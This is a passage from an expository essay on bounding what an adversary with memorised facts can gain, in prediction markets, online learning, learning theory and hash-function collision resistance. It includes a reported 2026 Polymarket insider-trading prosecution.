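*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a rule that does this. The operator opens with a probability for some event, and anyone may replace the current probability r with a new one, q. If the event happens, that person receives c × ln(q/r), where ln is the natural logarithm and c is an amount of money fixed by the operator. If it doesn't happen, the person receives c × ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)). A negative amount is a payment to the operator. People maximise the amount they expect to receive by entering the probability they believe.

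Suppose c = $100 and the opening probability is 0.5. Ann raises it to 0.8, and Ben, who knows that the event will happen, raises it almost to 1. When the event happens, Ann receives $47 and Ben $22. The total is $69, which is what Ben would have received for making the whole move alone. In general, the intermediate probabilities cancel, and the operator's loss depends only on the opening and final ones. If the opening probability of the true outcome is p, the operator loses at most

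c × ln(1/p).

With c = $100, that is $69 at p = 0.5 and $461 at p = 0.01.

A trader who knows that a one-cent share will pay $1 can multiply the first few cents by nearly 100. But the price rises with each purchase, so taking it from 1 cent to 50 cents means buying about 460 shares for $68, an average of about 15 cents each. The $461 limit covers all traders together and doesn't depend on what any of them know.

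This guarantee is uniform, but it doesn't conflict with the failure of the earlier one, which limited how many times a trader could multiply its wealth, however small the stake. Hanson's rule limits a sum of money on one question. The two quantities are closely related. In a market on a thousand equally likely outcomes, a trader who has memorised the right one can multiply a small stake by about a thousand, and the operator loses at most $691. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit to what the trader must memorise and about $69 to the operator's maximum loss.

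Hanson also showed that a market on every combination of several events costs no more to subsidise than a separate market on each event. Ten markets on yes-or-no questions, each opening at 0.5, can cost about $69 each, or $693 in all. A single market on all 1,024 combinations of answers, with equal opening prices, can also cost $693.

The expected loss is much smaller than the maximum if the opening probabilities are sound. Even if traders always know the answer, a question that opens at its true chance of 1 in 100 costs the operator $461 when the event happens and $1 when it doesn't, so the expected cost is about $5.60. But the limit applies to each question separately. A thousand questions that open at 0.5 could cost $69,000, and the rule doesn't limit what one well-informed trader can win over a lifetime.

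A dealer who wants to avoid subsidising the market can charge buyers more than they pay sellers. Glosten and Milgrom explained in 1985 how better-informed customers alone can give rise to this difference, called the bid-ask spread. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event with a 50% chance happens. One customer in five knows the answer, and the others buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it isn't, the next customer buys with probability 0.4. The event's probability is therefore 60% after an order to buy and 40% after an order to sell.

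The dealer can break even by selling at 60 cents and buying at 40. An informed customer gains 40 cents, and an uninformed one loses 10 cents on average. Since uninformed customers are four times as common, their losses cover the informed customers' gains. If more customers are informed, the spread has to widen, and if all of them are, the dealer must charge $1 and pay nothing, so trade stops. The dealer therefore has to estimate how many customers know the answer, and loses money on average if that estimate is too low.

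### A soldier's bets on a raid

American prosecutors allege that a customer of the prediction market Polymarket knew the answer to questions he bet on because he had helped to plan the event. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* (2026), Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army soldier, worked on the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela from around December 8, 2025. He allegedly opened a Polymarket account on about December 26 and staked about $33,034 on around 13 bets. He bet "yes" each time, on questions such as whether American forces would be in Venezuela or Maduro would be out of power by January 31. American forces seized Maduro on January 3, 2026, and Van Dyke allegedly made a profit of about $409,881.

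*U.S. soldier charged with suspected Polymarket insider trading over Maduro raid* (The Public's Radio) described the case as the first in which American officials brought criminal charges over prediction-market bets. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), and jury selection began on December 7, 2026.

On these figures, he got back about 13.4 times his stake. If every bet won, he paid an average of 7.5 cents for each dollar he collected, and if some lost, the winning bets cost even less per dollar. Prosecutors also attributed the size of the payout to the low probabilities the markets had put on these events, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*.

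The alleged secret was a single bit, "yes", but it could multiply a trader's stake by 13 because almost nobody else thought "yes" was likely. Under Hanson's rule with c = $100, an operator with an opening price of 7.5 cents would have lost at most $259 on such a question. But a market that small would have been of little use to people who wanted to place large bets, since each trade would have moved the price sharply. Raising c attracts more money and more information, but it increases the most that an insider can take in the same proportion.

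### Regret bounds from a betting market

Capping winnings can also limit how badly a decision-maker does over a fixed number of rounds. In the 2017 discussion, Kosoy guessed that the total error of forecasts from such a market would have a limit that depends on the correct model's starting weight. Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved a result of this form in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* and used it to limit the losses from bad decisions.

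In this setting, an agent chooses an action in each of T rounds, makes an observation, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of models of its environment. For each action, a model gives a set of probability distributions, and the environment may choose any of them. A household robot's model might predict a cup's movement precisely but allow a wide range of behaviour from the people in the room. This approach is called infra-Bayesian because it uses sets of distributions where Bayesian statistics would use a single one. The environment can react to everything the agent has done and store any number of hard facts, provided its behaviour stays within the sets of at least one model on the list.

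The agent forms its forecasts by running an internal betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's forecast lies far from the model's set. Another bettor profits when the market forecasts more reward than the agent receives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, as in the closed group of players with $1,024.

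With a thousand models, each model's bettor starts with about one two-thousandth of the wealth, so it can multiply its money by at most 2,000. Appel and Kosoy used this to limit the forecasts' total error. They measured each round's error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the forecast agrees with the true model and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors over all rounds add up to at most ln(2N/δ) for a list of N models.

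For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 12.2, of which 7.6 is ln 2,000 and 4.6 is an allowance for luck. The forecast can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more in at most 122 rounds, however many rounds there are. A million models would raise the limit only to 19.1.

Good forecasts don't guarantee good decisions, because an agent may need to try unpromising actions to find out which model is true. The decision-estimation coefficient measures this difficulty. Roughly, it is the reward per round that even a well-chosen mix of actions may give up while the models that the agent can't yet rule out differ from its forecasts by at most some distance ε. The bound of Appel and Kosoy is

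regret ≤ 2T × (coefficient at ε) + α + 2Tδ,

where ε is the square root of the forecast limit divided by T. The term α limits how much the market overestimates rewards in total, and it grows in proportion to √T for fixed δ. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the true model from the start.

Suppose the coefficient equals ε and there are a thousand models. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the terms come to about 699, 470 and 200, so the agent falls short by at most 0.14 per round on average. For a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.015 per round. The logical induction criterion could not provide limits like these, which apply to a stated number of rounds and hold for every model on the list.

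The agent gets this uniform guarantee by restricting it to cases where at least one model on the list is true. The list in this calculation is finite, but Appel and Kosoy extended the method to infinite lists that a finite number of models can approximate closely. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and the upper and lower bounds can be far apart. For example, if the coefficient shrinks in proportion to √ε, the upper bound grows roughly as T³ᐟ⁴ and the lower bound as T¹ᐟ².

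Stored facts do no damage here because of how regret is defined. Appel and Kosoy compared the agent with the best reward it could guarantee against the worst behaviour that the true model allows, so the benchmark already assumes an opponent who knows everything. An evaluator can always ensure that the list contains a true model by adding one that permits any behaviour. But if no other model on the list is true, the bound guarantees only about as much reward as the agent could have secured without learning anything.

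## Letting the sample size depend on the pattern to be learned

A memorised fact costs other people money in a market, whereas in learning theory it means the evaluator needs more examples. Suppose a bank wants a rule that separates honest payments from fraudulent ones. Each candidate rule, called a hypothesis, labels every possible payment 0 or 1. The bank tries the hypotheses on past payments whose correct labels it knows, and wants to promise that a hypothesis with few errors on this sample will make few errors later. The adversary is any hypothesis that does well on the sample and badly afterwards.

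### One sample size for every hypothesis

The uniform guarantee in this setting is called uniform convergence. A source produces m independent examples. A hypothesis's measured error is the share of those examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the chance that it gets the next one wrong. A class of hypotheses has uniform convergence if, for every margin ε and failure chance δ, some sample size m is large enough that, for any source, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in the class has a measured error within ε of its true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain that "uniform" refers to this single sample size, which must work for every hypothesis and every source.

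Every finite class has this property. Consider first a single hypothesis that the bank picked before seeing the sample. Its measured error is an average of m independent results, each 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality says that such an average misses its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). If there are H hypotheses, the chance that at least one of them misses is no more than the sum of their separate chances, 2H × e^(−2mε²). This is at most δ if

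m ≥ ln(2H/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05, a class of one hypothesis needs 738 examples and a class of a thousand needs about 2,120. Each doubling of the class adds one bit to the information needed to pick out a hypothesis, and 139 examples to the sample.

For the class of all labellings of 100 points, H is 2¹⁰⁰ and the formula gives about 14,600 examples. If the points are equally likely, the bank would see each one about 146 times, and it could have recorded the label the first time. The guarantee is true, but it requires so many examples that the bank would have no labels left to predict.

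Suppose instead that there are 10,000 equally likely points and the bank stops at 2,120 examples. Whichever examples turn up, the class of all labellings contains one that is right on all of them and wrong on every other point. Its measured error is 0 and its true error is at least 0.78. Hoeffding's inequality still ensures that most samples are representative for any labelling the bank fixes in advance, but this labelling depends on which examples turn up.

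Infinite classes can also have uniform convergence if they can't store large tables of arbitrary labels. One example is the class of rules "label a payment 1 if it is above t dollars", with one rule for each number t. No such rule can label a small payment 1 and a larger one 0, so the class can't produce every labelling of even two payments. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if one of these thresholds is exactly right, 74 examples are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that any threshold that fits all of them has a true error of at most 0.05.

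The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. For yes-or-no labels, a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of adjustable settings does not determine the VC dimension. For example, the rule "label x as 1 if sin(θx) is positive" has one setting, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite. For θ between 0 and 1, the labels of the points 2π, 4π, 8π and so on are the opposites of θ's successive binary digits, so a single value of θ can encode a list of labels of any length.

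### The labelling that defeats a given learner

A learner is a method that turns a sample into a hypothesis. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner, however clever, can succeed without some restriction on the class.

Suppose there are 2m equally likely points, each labelled by a fair coin toss, and the learner sees m examples. At least half the points are then unseen. The examples give no information about the labels of these points, so any prediction for one of them is wrong with probability 1/2, and the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. This is an average over all possible labellings, so for at least one of them the learner's expected error is 1/4 or more.

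On that labelling, the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the probability were lower, the expected error would be less than 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is 1/4. The lower bound on expected error rises as the number of points grows. With 100 times as many points as examples, by the same argument, the expected error on some labelling is at least 0.495, close to the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

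This labelling breaks the learner's guarantee, just as the one-line program defeated the exam. The labelling is a table with one bit per point, and the learner guesses too many of those bits wrong to meet the guarantee. Another learner with the same table hard-coded would make no errors.

If we toss the coins only after fixing the learner, as in the exam with a late draw, the learner's expected error is at least 1/4, no matter what it contains.

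### Charging for long descriptions

The proof for finite classes gave every hypothesis an equal share of the failure chance δ. That can't work for an infinite list, but the shares don't have to be equal. Structural risk minimisation, the method that Rob held up against the arbitrary order of traders, gives a hypothesis of weight w the share w × δ. As with traders, the weights add up to at most 1. Setting 2e^(−2mε²) equal to wδ and solving for ε gives that hypothesis its own margin:

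ε = √((ln(1/w) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis's measured error differs from its true error by at most that hypothesis's margin. If a hypothesis described in L bits has weight 2⁻ᴸ, its margin grows with the square root of L.

Suppose the bank has 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A pattern that takes 20 bits to describe has a margin of about 0.07. A 2,000-bit table, long enough to hold the label of every example in the sample, has a margin of about 0.59. The table's measured error is 0, but the guarantee is only that its true error is below about 0.59, which is weaker than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. If the 20-bit pattern has a measured error of 0.10, its true error is guaranteed to be below about 0.17. Structural risk minimisation selects the pattern because its measured error and margin have the smaller sum.

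The table may still be right about future payments, but the sample provides no evidence that it is, because some 2,000-bit table would have fitted the sample whatever the labels had been.

The number of examples the method's guarantee requires depends on the pattern to be learned. The chosen hypothesis has a sum no larger than the pattern's, so its true error exceeds the pattern's by at most twice the pattern's margin. With δ = 0.05, the bank needs 3,511 examples to come within 0.1 of the 20-bit pattern's true error, and about 278,000 for the 2,000-bit table. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate these numbers before the work starts, as they could the ceilings on traders' winnings. Each memorised bit doubled a trader's ceiling, but here it adds only about 139 examples.

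All this depends on fixing the descriptions before anyone looks at the sample. Someone who has seen the labels can invent a language in which "1" stands for the whole table that contains them. The table's description is then one bit long and the formula gives a margin of 0.03, but that margin is worthless because the table has been built into the language.

A learner can also give weights to whole classes of rules. Rules based on polynomials of degree n have VC dimension n + 1, but the class of such rules for all degrees together has infinite VC dimension. A learner that doesn't know the degree can give the class for degree n a weight proportional to 1/n². Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate that the number of extra examples it needs, compared with a learner that knows the degree, grows only with the logarithm of n.

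They also prove that a class of yes-or-no rules has a guarantee of this kind exactly when it is a countable union of classes that each have finite VC dimension. The class of all labellings of an infinite set is not such a union, so the no-free-lunch problem remains even when the sample size can depend on the labelling.

### Counting mistakes

Some guarantees hold even if the examples don't come from a random source. Suppose a learner predicts one label at a time, finds out after each prediction whether it was right, and knows that one of N hypotheses is always correct. The halving algorithm predicts the label chosen by the majority of the hypotheses that have made no errors so far. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of those hypotheses were also wrong and are removed. The correct hypothesis is never removed, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

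With a thousand hypotheses, the limit is 9 mistakes, however long the game lasts and whoever chooses the questions. If the hypotheses are all the possible labellings of 100 points, the limit is 100, so the learner could be wrong about every point the first time it comes up.

An infinite list needs a different rule. *When is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2024) describes the simplest one, which is to follow the first hypothesis on the list that has made no errors. If the n-th hypothesis is correct, the learner makes fewer than n mistakes. A weighted vote usually does much better. Each mistake at least halves the total weight of the surviving hypotheses, and that total can't fall below the weight w of the correct one, so there are at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. With weights based on length, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes on a 20-bit pattern and at most 2,000 on a 2,000-bit table.

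As in the market, these limits don't say when the mistakes will happen.

Counting hypotheses can also make a problem look harder than it is. Take the rules "label x as 1 only if x = c", with one rule for every real number c. There are uncountably many of these rules, but a learner that predicts 0 until its first mistake then knows c and makes no more mistakes. The right measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on every learner by choosing each question based on the earlier answers, provided some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels.

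No single limit on the number of mistakes holds for all whole-number thresholds. If 1,024 thresholds are possible, an opponent can force 10 mistakes by repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring the prediction wrong, and a wider range allows more. Yet a learner that works through a numbered list of the thresholds makes only finitely many mistakes, whichever threshold is correct.

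Lu proved that a learner can have a limit on its mistakes that depends only on the correct hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis class is a countable union of subclasses that each have a finite Littlestone dimension.

The learner runs the best algorithm for every subclass in parallel. It scores the algorithm for subclass n as n plus the mistakes that algorithm has made so far, and always follows the algorithm with the lowest score. Suppose the correct hypothesis is in subclass k, which has dimension d. Algorithm k makes at most d mistakes, so its score never exceeds d + k, and the learner never follows an algorithm whose number or mistake count is higher than d + k. The learner therefore makes at most (d + k)² mistakes. With d = 5 and k = 3, the limit is 64.

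For the converse, suppose some learner has a mistake limit for each hypothesis. We group together all the hypotheses with limit n. The learner makes at most n mistakes on any of them, so the group's Littlestone dimension is at most n.

Thresholds at arbitrary real numbers fail Lu's condition. A deterministic learner's next prediction depends only on the questions and labels it has already seen, so we can work out in advance a series of questions and labels that makes it wrong every time. We can also choose the questions so that they close in on a single real number. A threshold at that number was in the class from the start, and it gives every question the label the learner fails to predict. The number's infinite digits encode all of these labels.

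### How quickly errors can fall

With random examples, an evaluator may want to know how fast the error falls as the sample grows. Uniform bounds are a poor guide to this because, as Antos and Lugosi point out, the source that causes the largest error may change with the sample size, so the bounds don't describe progress on any single problem.

In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) fixed the source first and then let the sample grow. They considered only sources that the class can fit with arbitrarily small error. They defined a class as learnable at rate R if there is a learner such that, for every source, its expected error after n examples is at most C × R(cn), where the constants C and c may depend on the source. They proved that, under a mild technical condition, the best possible rate for any class of at least three hypotheses is exponential, proportional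 to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

Finite classes have the exponential rate. Suppose there are a thousand hypotheses and every wrong one errs on at least 1% of what the source produces. The chance that any wrong hypothesis fits all n examples is at most 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ, which is about two in a million for n = 2,000. However, the 1% figure depends on the source. If a wrong hypothesis errs only once in a million cases, 2,000 examples will probably include none of its errors, and the fast decline starts at a much larger n.

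Thresholds at real numbers have the 1/n rate, and the class of all labellings of an infinite set has the arbitrarily slow one.

A class can reach the fastest rate even without a uniform guarantee. Bousquet and colleagues give an example in which the points come in separate blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more. Each hypothesis labels the points of one block in any way it likes and every other point 0. The blocks get larger without limit, so the VC dimension is infinite and no single sample size works for all hypotheses. But the source has to stick to one hypothesis, so the first example labelled 1 reveals which block matters and leaves only finitely many possible labellings. If the source produces such an example with probability p, the chance of not having seen one after n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ.

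Two games determine which rate a class has. In the first, an opponent picks points one at a time and labels each after the learner predicts, always leaving at least one hypothesis that fits. If the learner can guarantee that it makes only finitely many mistakes, even with no fixed limit on their number, the rate is exponential. If it can't, the rate depends on a second, easier game. The opponent presents k points in round k, and the learner only has to name one pattern of labels that is not the true one. If the learner can guarantee that it fails only finitely many times, the rate is 1/n. Otherwise the class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

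Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, showed that every learner can be arbitrarily slow on some source. For any learner and any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero, there is a source on which the learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by more than the sequence's nth term, at infinitely many sample sizes n. The sequence could be 1/ln(ln n), which is still 0.30 after a trillion examples. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, stress that the source is the same for all those sample sizes, whereas the worst source in a uniform bound may change with n.

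Some learners converge on every source, so the pointwise guarantee is true, but it gives no rate of convergence. A source can spread its probability so thinly over an infinite list of points that the share on points nobody has seen shrinks as slowly as we like.

### Short patterns that take too long to find

The bounds so far count examples and mistakes but not computing time. A weighted vote among all programs, for instance, depends on what each program will eventually print, which no computer can work out in general. Ray Solomonoff faced the same obstacle with his 1964 proposal to predict any sequence by favouring short programs.

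*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) gives an efficient version under one assumption. The source is an unknown randomised program of s bits that prints a long sequence of symbols in at most t steps. At each position, the predictor sees the earlier symbols and gives probabilities for the next one. Its probability for any event must be within ε of the true one, except at a fraction δ of positions on average.

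If the predictor knows the length of the sequence in advance, a constant times s/(ε²δ) symbols are enough. For a 1,000-bit program and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a constant times a million. For fixed δ, the running time is a fixed power of t. A second algorithm doesn't need to know the length and stays fast even for small δ, but it uses many more symbols. In both cases the number of symbols grows in proportion to the length of the program, as the bank's sample size did. Hirahara and Nanashima also show that no predictor can avoid this growth, even with unlimited time.

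The assumption is that an efficient program can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. This would follow if problems whose solutions are quick to verify were easy to solve on average.

Most cryptographers expect the assumption to be false. A good cipher can stretch a 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. A program that estimated description lengths could distinguish these from truly random bits, which almost never have a short description. The cipher's output follows a pattern that takes perhaps a few thousand bits to describe, including the cipher's own program, but if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can predict it without the key. The bounds based on length would require relatively few examples, but finding the key would take more computing than anyone has. A learner with the key hard-coded could predict every bit.

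Without relying on any assumption, Hirahara and Nanashima also constructed an efficient predictor of single bits that succeeds, to any fixed accuracy, on every source where some efficient predictor does. It may be too slow for practical use, and it would fail on the cipher's output, as would every other efficient predictor.

### The strongest guarantee that can be had

An evaluator who can't have a uniform guarantee still has to choose among weaker ones. *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2022), a paper on the philosophy of induction, offers two guidelines, "look for what can be achieved" and "achieve the best we can have". Under these guidelines, if a problem has a single highest achievable standard of convergence, the best methods must meet it.

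Lin applies this to someone who watches ravens and wants to know whether all of them are black. With a uniform guarantee, the answer would be right in every possible world after some fixed number of observations. No method has such a guarantee, since the first white raven may appear after any number of black ones. But if any white raven would be seen sooner or later, a method that answers "yes" until one appears, and "no" from then on, is eventually right in every world. This method has a pointwise guarantee, so by Lin's standard a method without one is not among the best for this problem.

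Lin's standard doesn't take speed into account, so two methods that are both eventually right everywhere can satisfy it equally, even if only one comes with a calculable sample size. An evaluator with a deadline would also count a calculable sample size as worth achieving, and structural risk minimisation can sometimes provide one when a uniform guarantee is unavailable.

In a harder version of the problem, a white raven may exist but never be observed. A world with such a raven and a world without one produce the same observations, so no method can be right in both, and even the pointwise guarantee fails. Lin then looks for the highest weaker standard that a method can meet. It requires the method to converge to the truth in almost all worlds, in a precise topological sense, and no other method may converge in all the same worlds and more. The method must also never abandon a true answer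 once it has given it. Lin proves that only methods that infer "all ravens are black" after seeing only black ravens can meet this standard. In the world with the hidden white raven, such a method settles permanently on the wrong answer.

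## Drawing the secret after the attacker has prepared: hash functions

A learner can tolerate a few mistakes while it gathers examples, but a bank that accepts one forged signature may lose everything in the account. Cryptographers therefore try to keep the chance of even one successful attack tiny. Hash functions are the clearest example of how one short stored fact can raise that chance from almost nothing to certainty.

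A hash function turns a file into a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always returns 256 bits. Someone who downloads a program can hash it and compare the result with the hash on the publisher's website. Many digital signature methods accept only short inputs, so a person signing a contract hashes it and signs the hash. If two contracts have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. A cheat who has two such contracts, one harmless and one harmful, can get the harmless one signed and present the harmful one in court.

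A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. A short program that prints one always exists, as Rogaway observed, but finding a collision by brute force is slow. Among T hashes there are about T²/2 pairs, and if the hashes behave like random draws from N possible values, each pair matches with probability 1/N. The search is therefore likely to succeed once T is close to √N. This is called a birthday attack, because the same calculation explains why a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

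### The SHA-1 collision

NIST, the American standards agency, issued the hash function SHA-1 in 1995. Its outputs have 160 bits, so a birthday attack takes about 2⁸⁰ hashes to find a collision. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that they expected to need only about 2⁶⁹. Nobody had carried it out when Rogaway was writing, so no SHA-1 collision was known.

In February 2017 a team from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The search took around 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, about 130,000 times fewer than a birthday attack would need. Anyone can download the two files and check them in a fraction of a second. The collision had existed since NIST fixed the function, but attackers couldn't copy it from a website until 2017.

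Anyone with the two files can also make any number of further collisions. SHA-1 processes a file block by block, carrying forward only a 160-bit summary of the blocks so far. Once two files of equal length have reached the same summary, adding the same ending to both gives another colliding pair.

### Adding a salt

A salt is a random value hashed along with the file, so that each salt selects a different function. If someone draws the salt after the attacker has prepared, a stored collision will almost never work for the function it selects. The salt can then be public, because it only has to be unpredictable before the draw. This is like the exam with the late draw, except that an attacker who sees the salt can still start searching for a collision.

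The salt has to be long. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit salts. A table with one collision for each, stored as two 32-byte messages, would take up 275 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Preparing the table would require billions of separate searches, but a promise that counts only storage and running time does not include that work, as with the AES tables. With 128-bit salts, a table covering a billionth of them would need more than 10²⁹ entries.

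It also matters who draws the salt and how long it is used. A signer who plans to disown a contract later could choose a salt for which they already have a collision. If a standards body drew one salt and everyone used it for thirty years, they would again be using a single fixed function, and the first published collision would work for every later attacker.

Some theorists treat SHA-1 as if it already had a salt, by imagining that NIST drew the function's fixed 160-bit starting value at random. Rogaway found this unconvincing, because NIST never said it had done so and the value doesn't look random. If we reverse the order of the bytes in each group of eight hexadecimal digits, the first 32 digits count up from 0 to F and back down to 0. Rogaway also thought a method for finding collisions from this starting value would probably work from others. A salt makes a stored collision useless,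 but an attacker with a stored method can run it again for the new salt.

Ghoshal and Komargodski note in *On Time-Space Tradeoffs for Bounded-Length Collisions in Merkle-Damgård Hashing* that designers usually fix the starting value, which leaves the function open to an attacker with a hard-coded collision. Many applications then add their own salt to the input. Password storage is the most familiar example.

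A website stores hashes of its users' passwords, and a thief who steals them has to work backwards from each hash to a password. With 2⁶⁰ equally likely passwords, that could take 2⁶⁰ guesses. In *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, Dodis, Guo and Katz describe how preparation shortens the work. A complete table of passwords and hashes makes each lookup almost instant, and a smaller table devised by Martin Hellman needs only about 2⁴⁰ entries and 2⁴⁰ steps per password. But Dodis and colleagues proved that if the site draws a separate 60-bit salt for each user, a thief with that much storage and time has only about a one-in-a-million chance of recovering a given password, roughly the same as without a table. Their proof treats the hash function as perfectly random.

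### Limiting what the attacker can store

A salt helps only if the attacker can't store an answer for every possible salt, so a precise guarantee also needs a limit on advice. Cryptographers calculate such guarantees in the auxiliary-input random oracle model. *Time-Space Tradeoffs and Short Collisions in Merkle-Damgård Hash Functions*, by Akshima, Cash and colleagues, credits the model to Dominique Unruh. The model replaces the hash function with a huge table of random entries. The attacker first reads the whole table, thinks for as long as it likes, and writes down S bits of advice. Someone then draws the salt. After that, the attacker has only the salt and its S bits, and can look up only T entries.

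The model doesn't limit how long the attacker can prepare, so its guarantees hold even against attackers who have memorised facts that no human could find. They apply uniformly to every attacker within the limits S and T.

Suppose each message takes a single lookup, with K possible salts and N possible hashes. The attacker can store collisions for about S salts, if we ignore the space that each one takes up, and the salt drawn is one of these with probability S/K. If it isn't, the attacker can search afresh, with a chance of about T²/N. Dodis and colleagues proved that no attack does noticeably better than

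S/K + T²/N.

More ingenious advice doesn't help much because S bits allow only 2ˢ different strings. A string chosen before the table exists contains no information about it, so it's extremely unlikely to give the attacker an unusually high success rate across the salts. If the chance of this is far below 2⁻ˢ for each string, then probably none of the 2ˢ strings will do so, including the one the attacker picks after seeing the table. The bank's bound for a finite class of hypotheses used the same kind of counting argument. Akshima and colleagues trace this style of proof to Russell Impagliazzo. Dodis and colleagues argued instead that an attacker who won too often could be used to compress a random table into fewer bits than it contains, which is impossible.

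### Chains of blocks

Real hash functions have to handle long messages. MD5, SHA-1 and the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, do this with the Merkle–Damgård design, the block-by-block method that made the SHA-1 collision so easy to extend. It combines the salt with the first block to get a new value, combines that value with the second block, and so on. The last value is the hash.

This makes stored advice much more powerful, because every intermediate value acts as a new salt. An attacker with no stored collision for the salt that was drawn only has to steer the calculation to some value for which it has one.

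To do this, the attacker prepares about S chains. Each begins at some value and continues for T steps, with a block of zeros at every step. The attacker stores a collision for the value at the end of each chain and throws the rest of the chain away. During the attack, it begins with the salt and a random block and then adds blocks of zeros. There are about S × T values on the chains, so each step lands on one of them with a chance of about ST/N. From there, further zeros lead to the end of that chain, where the stored collision is waiting. Over T steps, the chance of success is therefore about

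ST²/N.

For a function with 180-bit outputs, an attacker with 2⁶⁰ bits of advice has a good chance of finding a collision in 2⁶⁰ lookups, whereas a birthday attack needs about 2⁹⁰ lookups.

Coretti, Dodis, Guo and Steinberger, who found an attack of this strength, also proved that no other attack does much better. Using an idea of Unruh's, they replaced the advice with the right to choose P entries of the table before the rest is filled in at random. If P is about S × T, this right helps the attacker at least about as much as S bits of advice. The attacker then makes progress when a lookup returns a value the attacker has already seen or one that belongs to a chosen entry. The chance of this is at most about (P + T)/N for each lookup, and so at most about (P + T)T/N over T lookups. With P = ST, this is about ST²/N.

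Akshima and colleagues tried the bound on values that suit SHA-256, with S = 2⁷⁰, T = 2⁹⁵ and N = 2²⁵⁶. Advice of size S would fill about 150 exabytes. An attacker without advice has a chance of about 2¹⁹⁰/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻⁶⁶, or one in 74 quintillion. With advice, the bound is 2⁷⁰ × 2¹⁹⁰/2²⁵⁶ = 16, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. For messages that take a single lookup, the same advice would add only 2⁻¹⁸⁶ to the attacker's chance.

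The attack works in the model, so a cleverer proof wouldn't rescue the guarantee. With S = 2⁷⁰, the attack has a good chance of success once T reaches about 2⁹³. But each of the colliding messages is then about 2⁹³ blocks long. At 64 bytes a block, that is more than 10²⁹ bytes, too long for anyone to store or send.

An evaluator can therefore add a limit on length. Akshima and colleagues found an attack that produces collisions of at most B blocks with a probability of about STB/N, and conjectured that the best possible probability is about (STB + T²)/N. For files of up to 16 megabytes, B is 2¹⁸, so the advice would add 2⁻⁷³ to the attacker's probability of 2⁻⁶⁶, an increase of less than 1%.

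Akshima and colleagues proved the conjecture for two-block collisions. Ghoshal and Komargodski proved it for any fixed number of blocks, and for longer messages if S⁴B² is at most about T. Neither result covers the 16-megabyte case, where S⁴B² is 2³¹⁶ and T is 2⁹⁵. An evaluator who quoted the 2⁻⁷³ would therefore need another proof or have to say that the figure rests on a conjecture.

These calculations also assume that the hash function behaves like a table of random entries, but a real one is a short public formula that attackers can study. For 2⁶³ lookups and 160-bit outputs, T²/N is about one in 17 billion. The 2017 team still found a SHA-1 collision with work equivalent to about 2⁶³ lookups, because SHA-1 doesn't behave like a random table.

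### Turning every attack into a collision

Rogaway proposes an explicit reduction, a recipe that turns any known attack on a system into a known collision. The reduction needs neither a salt nor a random table. One of Rogaway's examples is hashing a document and signing the hash.

The attacker may ask for signatures on any documents it likes, and it wins by producing a valid signature on a document it never submitted. The recipe runs the attacker, lists the documents it submits, and compares their hashes with the hash of the forged document. If the forged document has the same hash as one on the list, the two form a collision. If its hash is new, the attacker has produced a signature on a short string that the signer never signed, so it has broken the underlying signing method.

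Whenever the attacker succeeds, it either produces a collision or breaks the signing method, so if it succeeds 30% of the time, the chances of these two outcomes add up to 30%. The only extra work is hashing and comparing documents, which anyone who can run the attacking program can do, even if they can't see inside it.

The drawback is that the guarantee now depends on what people know. If the signing method is sound and nobody knows a collision, nobody knows how to forge signatures on documents. Rogaway's theorem is as true of SHA-1 today as it was in 2007, but everyone now has a collision, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to trust signatures that rely on SHA-1.

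### HAWK and the missing symmetry

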